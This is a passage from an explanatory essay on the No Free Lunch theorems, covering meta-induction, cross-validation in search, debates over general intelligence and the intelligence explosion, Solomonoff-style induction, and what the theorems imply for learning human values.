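Their answer narrows down Wolpert's unwritten prior. On a large problem with randomly drawn examples, someone who prefers cross-validation has to assume only that the candidates differ appreciably in quality, and nothing more specific about $f$.

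### Head-to-head comparisons

Together, the two bounds limit how much worse cross-validation can do than anti-cross-validation, which neither side of the argument spells out. In the example with ten algorithms, cross-validation's expected error is at most 0.015 above the best candidate's, and anti-cross-validation's is at most 0.015 below the worst candidate's. Cross-validation's expected error can therefore never be more than 0.03 above anti-cross-validation's, but it can be far lower. If the best candidate has an error of 0.05 and the worst 0.60, it is lower by at least 0.52. The learning theorem still holds because a great many small losses for cross-validation balance its large wins.

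The theorems equate the average performance of two algorithms, but they don't constrain how the algorithms' results compare on individual problems. One algorithm may outperform another by a wide margin on some functions without ever doing worse by that margin. Wolpert calls this asymmetry a "head-to-head" distinction. In his chapter, he speculates that such distinctions might eventually provide a rationale for preferring cross-validation to anti-cross-validation.

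Free lunches also exist in co-evolution, where several players develop against each other. Wolpert and Macready showed in 2005 that when players train together to produce a champion, some training algorithms are better than others even when all problems are weighted equally. The champion's success depends on how later opponents respond, not only on the outcomes seen in training, so the counting argument behind the search theorem does not apply. Wolpert suggests that head-to-head distinctions may have mattered for evolution by natural selection, where organisms compete directly.

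### Meta-induction

Schurz bases an answer to Hume on a guarantee of this comparative kind. He argues that meta-induction, which predicts by relying on whichever methods have predicted best so far, is the best strategy available whatever happens. He does not try to show that induction will succeed.

The simplest version copies the current leader, and it can fail badly. If one method always predicts 1, another always predicts 0, and each event is the opposite of the copier's prediction, then the copier is never right, although at least one of the two methods is right at least half the time. A better version predicts a weighted average, with each method's weight proportional to $e^{\eta S}$, where $S$ is the method's total score so far and $\eta$ shrinks slowly over the rounds. In this example it would predict about 1/2 and lose about half a point per round, which is no worse than the methods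 it averages.

With $m$ methods and $n$ rounds, this weighted version's average score is at most $1.77\sqrt{\ln m / n}$ below that of the best method in the pool. With ten methods, the gap is at most 0.27 after 100 rounds and 0.027 after 10,000. The result holds for every sequence of events, even if one of the methods is a clairvoyant's. It requires that the meta-inductivist can see the other methods' predictions, that predictions can be fractions such as 0.7, and that the loss function is convex, meaning that the loss of an averaged prediction is never more than the average loss of the individual predictions.

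Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, divides the meta-inductive argument for induction into two steps. The a priori step is meant to show that meta-induction is optimal, and the a posteriori step that it selects ordinary induction in our world, because ordinary inductive methods have the better record. Schurz thinks this avoids the circularity Hume identified, because the reason for following the record is a theorem, not the record itself.

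Wolpert accepts the mathematics of meta-induction. He translates the prediction game into supervised learning, with the number of each round as the input and the event as the output, and points out that the average loss over all functions is still the same for every strategy. Meta-induction does have a real free lunch, but in head-to-head comparisons with other strategies. He says that whether this is a reason to use it is a "nuanced topic", and that under the most conventional forms of Bayesian decision theory it is not. A Bayesian picks the method with the lowest expected loss, and the expected difference between two methods' losses is just the difference between their expected losses, so the choice doesn't depend on how their losses match up from one function to the next. Wolpert adds that scientists don't revise their theories after every new observation, as the guarantee assumes, so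 it offers little support for induction as they practise it.

Schurz gives separate replies for the long run and the short run. In the long run, he says, the conflict with the theorems is only apparent. A uniform prior over endless sequences makes every event a fair coin toss, so it gives probability zero to the set of sequences on which meta-induction outdoes an inferior method. There are uncountably many such sequences, and they are the only ones in which intelligent prediction has a chance of succeeding. He sees no reason to rule them out in advance.

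He concedes that meta-induction does slightly worse in the short run because it has to find out which methods are good. He argues that this drawback is worth accepting, because the strategy scores highly in regular environments and avoids heavy losses in hostile ones, and he cites computer simulations in support. He also says that Wolpert's head-to-head distinctions come close to his own account of the short run. In reply to Wolpert's example of a prior that favours the "anti" method, he says that meta-induction could add that method to its pool. Its success would then approach that of the "anti" method wherever that method was best.

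Wolpert attributes to Schurz a prior on which all frequencies of 1s are equally likely, and objects that statistical physics, which thousands of experiments support, assigns equal probability to patterns instead. Schurz replies that he never expressed a preference for this prior. He says it belongs to followers of Laplace, who mean it as a degree of belief, not a physical chance. The guarantee supports his main point, since it involves no prior.

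The two men therefore disagree mostly about what counts as a justification. Anyone who wants to avoid falling far behind the best available method has a good reason to use meta-induction, and that reason doesn't depend on a prior. But the theorem gives no information about whether tomorrow's predictions will be accurate, because every method in the pool may fail. The guarantee also compares meta-induction only with the methods in the pool, and Sterkenburg writes in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* (2019) that which alternative strategies to include is a subtle question that needs further work.

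### Moving cross-validation from learning to search

Cross-validation has also been used in practice, including in search, a field for which it was not designed. Wolpert describes a "dictionary" that translates learning techniques into search techniques. It applies to search algorithms that repeatedly use the points evaluated so far to build a probability distribution over inputs, then draw new points from it and evaluate them. Choosing a good distribution from a limited number of points is formally the same problem as choosing a good hypothesis from a training set, and it carries the same risk of overfitting, or fitting the accidents of a small sample.

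In the dictionary, the points already evaluated correspond to the training set, and the search algorithm's settings correspond to a learning algorithm's settings. A search can therefore use cross-validation to adjust its settings while it runs, without evaluating any new points. In *Parametric Learning and Monte Carlo Optimization* (2007), Wolpert and Rajnarayan propose similar uses for other techniques. Bagging and boosting, which train many versions of a learner on altered data, would reuse old points, and stacking would combine several settings instead of choosing one.

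Rajnarayan and Wolpert (2008), in *Bias-Variance Techniques for Monte Carlo Optimization*, tested the idea on the cross-entropy method. This method draws a batch of points from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, keeps the best few per cent, fits a new distribution to those, and draws again. Keeping too many points slows convergence, and keeping too few can make the method settle on a bad answer. Users normally fix the percentage in advance, but Rajnarayan and Wolpert chose it at every step by four-fold cross-validation. They fitted distributions to three quarters of the points, used the remaining quarter to estimate the average objective value under each distribution, and kept the percentage with the lowest estimate.

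They compared this with fixed settings of 5, 10 and 15 per cent, using either a single Gaussian or a mixture of three. With mixtures, cross-validation also chose the number of components, from one to three. They ran every version 100 times on each of eight test problems with four to eight dimensions. In each trial, all versions started from the same points.

| Test problem | Result of using cross-validation |
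|---|---|
| Hartman (6 dimensions) | No visible difference in mean result; median distance from the optimum many orders of magnitude smaller |
| Woods (4) | Faster early progress with a single Gaussian and a final result no worse; much better median with mixtures |
| Shekel family (4) | Much better median with mixtures; final means uncertain |
| Hougen (5) | Faster early progress; every version eventually reached the optimum |
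| Rosenbrock (4 and 8) | Every version did very poorly; cross-validation perhaps slightly better |

Rajnarayan and Wolpert conclude that cross-validation often improved performance considerably and never made it worse. The gains were clearest in early progress and median results, and they say that more trials would be needed to compare the final means for the Shekel problems with a single Gaussian. They compared cross-validation only with fixed settings of the same method, on low-dimensional functions given by short formulas.

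Wolpert states that results like these give such algorithms no formal justification, because "NFL for search cannot be circumvented". The eight test problems are evidence about a ninth only if one already assumes that the ninth will resemble them, so the experimenters are in the same position as the observers of Smith and Jones.

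## Testing claims about general AI

Wolpert's chapter deals with search, supervised learning and the scientific method, not general AI. Other people have drawn the conclusions about AI. AISafety.info's *What are the no free lunch theorems*, an explainer from a website about AI risk, reports the argument that fully general intelligence is impossible, so worries about artificial general intelligence (AGI) are overblown. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes more carefully that anyone who claims a system can learn generally is assuming some distribution of tasks.

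The careful version follows from the inner product formula, but the stronger one is true only if "fully general" means good at nearly all possible functions, counted equally. Suppose a learner has to label 100 unseen inputs 0 or 1. Whatever it guesses, it will get 60 or more right on fewer than 3 per cent of the possible labelings. Good performance on most functions is as impossible as good performance on every function if they all count equally. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a forum post, therefore doesn't quite succeed in dismissing the theorems as uninteresting on the grounds that people need good performance only in almost all environments. People need good performance on the problems they are likely to meet, which may be a tiny share of all functions.

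### Specialists and generalists

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, use the theorems against some definitions of AGI. They reject any definition that covers everything computable, which they consider infeasible because no single algorithm is best for every problem. They want the field to aim instead for a system that can learn to outdo people at anything people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns.

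Many of the definitions that Goldfeder and colleagues survey are narrower, such as matching a well-educated adult or doing most economically valuable work. They reject these definitions because they don't think such abilities should be called "general". The theorems concern performance averaged equally over all functions, so they allow an AI to outperform people at every task people perform if it does worse on enough other functions. Those could all be patternless functions that nobody needs to predict. The goal that Goldfeder and colleagues propose is also limited to useful tasks, so the theorems don't count against it either.

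They also cite the theorems to argue that an AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry will not match a protein specialist unless it develops specialised parts of its own. But over all functions a specialist only ties with a generalist, and on any smaller set of problems either could do better. In the three-input search example, trying $c$ then $b$ finds a 1 in six of the eight problems. No order does better on (0, 0, 1), and succeeding on five other problems doesn't make this one any worse there. It does fail on (1, 0, 0), where trying $a$ then $b$ would have succeeded.

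Goldfeder and colleagues also offer what they call a different framing of the theorem. A system that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do better. This argument is separate from the theorems, which include no limit on energy and don't account for running time. It also assumes that effort spent on one task does little for the others. Suppose ten tasks each need ten units of training. Ten specialists use 100 units. If eight of the ten units teach something that all the tasks share, a single system needs those eight only once, plus two for each task, for a total of 28.

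Only evidence can show which case is closer to the truth, and Goldfeder and colleagues cite some for both. Training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure, and it can hurt when they compete for the same parts of a network. AlphaFold, built specifically to predict protein structures, shows what a system can achieve by concentrating on one domain. Goldfeder and colleagues also cite proofs that planning quickly becomes intractable in the worst case. Those proofs are a good reason not to expect one planner to handle arbitrary environments efficiently, but they come from complexity theory, not from the No Free Lunch theorems.

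The neuroscientist Blake Richards had argued similarly in an earlier interview, but he treated the two steps separately. He took the theorem to rule out an AI that is good at literally anything. He acknowledged that the tasks people care about are a much smaller set, for which nobody has such a proof. He doubted that one system would ever handle protein folding, traffic and conversation because the networks of the time transferred skills so poorly to unrelated tasks.

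Goldfeder and colleagues are right that good performance requires assumptions about the problems an algorithm will face. The theorems don't determine how many useful problems a single set of assumptions can cover.

### Learning anything computable

LeCun had already made part of this case on a podcast, where he said that human intelligence only seems general and is highly specialised, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied on X in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the distribution it is learning. But he argued that a general system can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He added that brains and AI foundation models are approximately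 Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer that can run any program.

Goldfeder and colleagues answer that this misses the point even if it is true of brains. People have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and they feel general because they can't perceive the problems they are unable to handle.

The ability to run any program is also different from the ability to predict unseen cases. In the four-input example, one trivial program produces 0000 and another produces 0001. A machine that can run both still has to guess the fourth label after seeing three 0s, because being able to run them is no reason to prefer one over the other.

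More data will eventually answer the question, but the amount needed can approach the total number of possible cases. In *Overfitting has a limitation*, Suzuki and Wang (2025) prove a No Free Lunch theorem for examples drawn from a non-uniform distribution. The number of examples needed for successful learning grows with the exponential of the distribution's Rényi entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability. For a uniform distribution over $N$ possible cases, that exponential is $N$. With 40 yes-or-no features and all combinations equally likely, $N$ is about 1.1 trillion, so the learner would have to see a sizeable share of the cases it is meant to predict. A more uneven distribution requires less data. Suzuki and Wang also prove that enough data, relative to this entropy, keeps the gap between training error and true error small however large the model is.

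Even unlimited data would not make Hassabis's statement true of any single learning method. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, summarizes an argument for this by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable method that assigns probabilities to the next bit of a sequence, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the method gives a probability of at most 1/2. The sequence is computable because the method is, yet the method never learns to predict it. A different method could predict this sequence perfectly by having the program for it built in, but that method would fail on another sequence. A machine that can run every program therefore can't have a computable procedure that always finds the right one.

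The reply about slivers also has a gap, because a tiny share of all functions could still include nearly every problem that anyone will want to solve.

### An argument against an intelligence explosion

François Chollet, who created the Keras neural network library, used the theorem in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". An intelligence explosion is a process in which AIs design successively better AIs until they far surpass people. Chollet wrote that there is "no such thing as 'general' intelligence", and that we know this from the theorem because no algorithm can outperform chance across all possible problems. He concluded that if intelligence is a problem-solving algorithm, it makes sense only in relation to a specific problem.

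Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He accepts the theorem but denies that it matters in our universe, which is full of patterns. He quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who called the theorem trivial and said that citing it to show anything useful about AI's limits was "not a promising sign".

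Yudkowsky illustrates his view with ways of predicting coin flips. One rule always gives heads a probability of 0.73, which is ideal for a coin with that bias. Laplace's rule of succession gives heads a probability of $(M+1)/(M+N+2)$ after $M$ heads and $N$ tails, so it can adapt to a coin with any bias. A person can also notice a repeating pattern such as HTTHTT, which Laplace's rule misses. Solomonoff's method, which favours short programs, would detect any pattern that a program much shorter than the data could produce. Each predictor suits a wider range of patterned worlds than the one before, and Yudkowsky says that none of them has to do much worse than 50–50 guessing in a world without patterns.

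We can easily calculate how much predictive accuracy Laplace's rule loses by being this flexible. Suppose a predictor's penalty for each flip is $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The table shows the approximate expected penalties over 1,000 flips.

| Coin | Always predicting 50–50 | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | 1,000 bits | 1,004 bits |
| 73 per cent heads | 1,000 bits | 846 bits |

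Using Laplace's rule risks losing about 4 bits for a chance to save about 154. It still isn't worth using if all sequences of 1,000 flips are equally likely, because nearly all of them look like fair coin flips. The two predictors don't tie on average here because this penalty is not homogeneous. Yudkowsky's ranking therefore depends on his premise that the world is patterned, which is a claim about $P(f)$ that few people would dispute. Given that premise, one algorithm can be more general than another in a useful sense, and Chollet's conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem.

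### Learning a bias from past problems

A learner might be able to find out which patterns to expect by studying the problems it has already solved. Wolpert considers a similar proposal for search, which is to record how well algorithms did on a sample of real problems and then train a learning algorithm on those records to predict how they will compare on new problems. He points out that the No Free Lunch theorem for learning applies to that learning algorithm too.

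Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, state the point as a formal result, which they call Meta-No Free Lunch. They treat each past problem as one input and the whole function that solved it as the output. If a problem has $n$ inputs and $k$ possible outputs for each, any of $k^n$ functions could come next. However many problems the learner has seen, the same number of possible histories leads to each of these functions. The learner therefore can't use earlier problems to favour any function unless it already had a bias about how problems resemble one another.

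Ebtekar and colleagues apply this to evolution, the obvious example of learning from nothing. Imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers. Every day the environment presents a number, and only the creatures that return it unchanged survive. If the first three numbers are 4, 8 and 11, every creature left after three days returns those three correctly. But if all functions were equally common at the start, only one survivor in 19 would get a new number right on the fourth day, no better than chance. Creatures that return every number unchanged would be no more common than those that compute $x^3-4x^2-6x+9$ and keep the remainder after dividing by 19, a formula that also fits the first three days but turns 0 into 9. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that in real biology, simple functions were more common at the start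 because molecules form simple circuits more often than complicated ones.

They propose Solomonoff's preference for short programs as the bias, with a change meant to deal with the choice of programming language. They measure a program's length relative to an "information vantage point", meaning everything the predictor can already look up. Someone who has never seen *Hamlet* needs the full text to specify it, whereas someone with a copy needs only the title. In the same way, a short program can use any language, software library or data set that the predictor already has.

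Their main theorem compares this predictor, $M^q$, with any rival, $\mu_p$:

$$L(M^q,x)-L(\mu_p,x)\le MI^q(p:x)+c$$

Here $q$ is the background information, $p$ is the rival's code, and $x$ is the data to predict. $L$ is the total penalty in bits, as in the coin example, and $c$ is a constant that depends only on the reference computer. $MI^q(p:x)$ is the amount of information about the data that is in the rival's code but not in the background.

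A simpler bound shows why something like this should hold. $M^q$ averages the predictions of all programs and gives more weight to shorter ones. If a rival has weight $w$ in the average, $M^q$ gives the data at least $w$ times the probability that the rival gives it, so the penalty for $M^q$ is at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits greater than the rival's. For a rival that takes 100 bits to specify, the difference is at most about 100 bits in total, even over a million predictions. The full theorem adds that only the part of the rival's code that bears on the data matters. A program containing next year's sports results could beat $M^q$ by a wide margin, but nobody has a way to write one.

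This is a comparative guarantee like the one for meta-induction, and Ebtekar and colleagues say that Schurz inspired their argument. They acknowledge that $M^q$ may predict badly, and promise only that no realistic alternative will do much better. No computer can run $M^q$ exactly, and the constants can be large when the alternative is a specialised method that uses background knowledge missing from $q$.

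Wolpert would agree with the first half of this argument, since Ebtekar and colleagues cite him for it. He would probably answer the second half as he answered Lattimore and Hutter, that a preference for short programs is itself a prior, and as he answered Schurz, that a comparative guarantee gives a conventional Bayesian no reason to choose a method.

### Short programs as an account of modern AI

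Goldblum, Finzi, Rowan and Wilson had earlier proposed a less formal version of this idea in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023). They argue that the problems people care about share much of their structure, and that neural networks have a bias that suits it. Almost all possible data sets are as incompressible as a run of coin tosses, but such data are extremely rare in practice. On this account, when a single model does well at many seemingly unrelated tasks, its success is evidence that the problems people set have more in common than randomly chosen functions would, and not evidence against the theorems.

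Ebtekar and colleagues don't disagree, but they ask what the complexity is measured relative to and why anyone should expect the pattern to continue. An answer that relies on past success is subject to Meta-No Free Lunch.

They call their evidence about current AI systems preliminary. Part of it concerns networks before training. They cite a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that, in wide networks, an unusually large share of the possible settings computes functions that much narrower networks can also compute. Picking settings at random until they fit the data would therefore tend to produce a simpler function. Other work concerns language models, which can learn a new task from examples in their input. Some researchers have argued that this resembles Solomonoff's method, and Grau-Moya and colleagues trained a network to approximate the method using only data from randomly generated programs.

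Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the training data can't fully explain that last result. No matter how the data arose, many functions fit them but differ everywhere else, so the network must have some bias of its own. Networks can represent almost any function, but that doesn't explain the result either, because histograms can too. It is still unknown whether the known bias of networks extends to short programs in general.

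Sterkenburg doubts that Solomonoff's method will explain much about deep learning. In an experiment he discusses, Mingard and colleagues gave networks random settings and recorded which yes-or-no functions they computed. Functions that a standard compression algorithm could shorten came up far more often than others. Sterkenburg finds this interesting, but objects to treating the result as an approximation of a universal preference for simplicity. With a suitable choice of universal computer and limits on running time, any computable method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's, so the description rules nothing out. Real approximations also lose what made the original attractive, its ability to eventually learn every computable pattern.

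The vantage point of Ebtekar and colleagues partly addresses the worry about which computer to choose, but not the objection about approximations, since every real model has limits. Both sides agree that the next thing to study is the particular bias that successful networks have before they see any data. Sterkenburg adds that researchers need to know which kinds of data that bias is appropriate for.

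### Learning human values

The theorems also apply to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. One approach has a system learn human values from examples of people's judgements. Suppose people have labelled 1,000 actions acceptable or unacceptable. Of all the rules that fit those labels, half would classify any given new action as acceptable and half would not. So no method is guaranteed to learn human values without assuming something about those values or about how the examples relate to new cases. For the same reason, no method is guaranteed to always recognise when it is about to be wrong.

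The theorems don't show that machines can't learn human values. The same reasoning applies to recognising cats in photographs, which machines do well because their assumptions happen to hold for photographs. For values, designers have to state their assumptions, for instance that people judge similar actions alike, and say which similarities count. They then need to ask whether those assumptions still hold in situations unlike the examples, such as when the system has far more power than it had in training.
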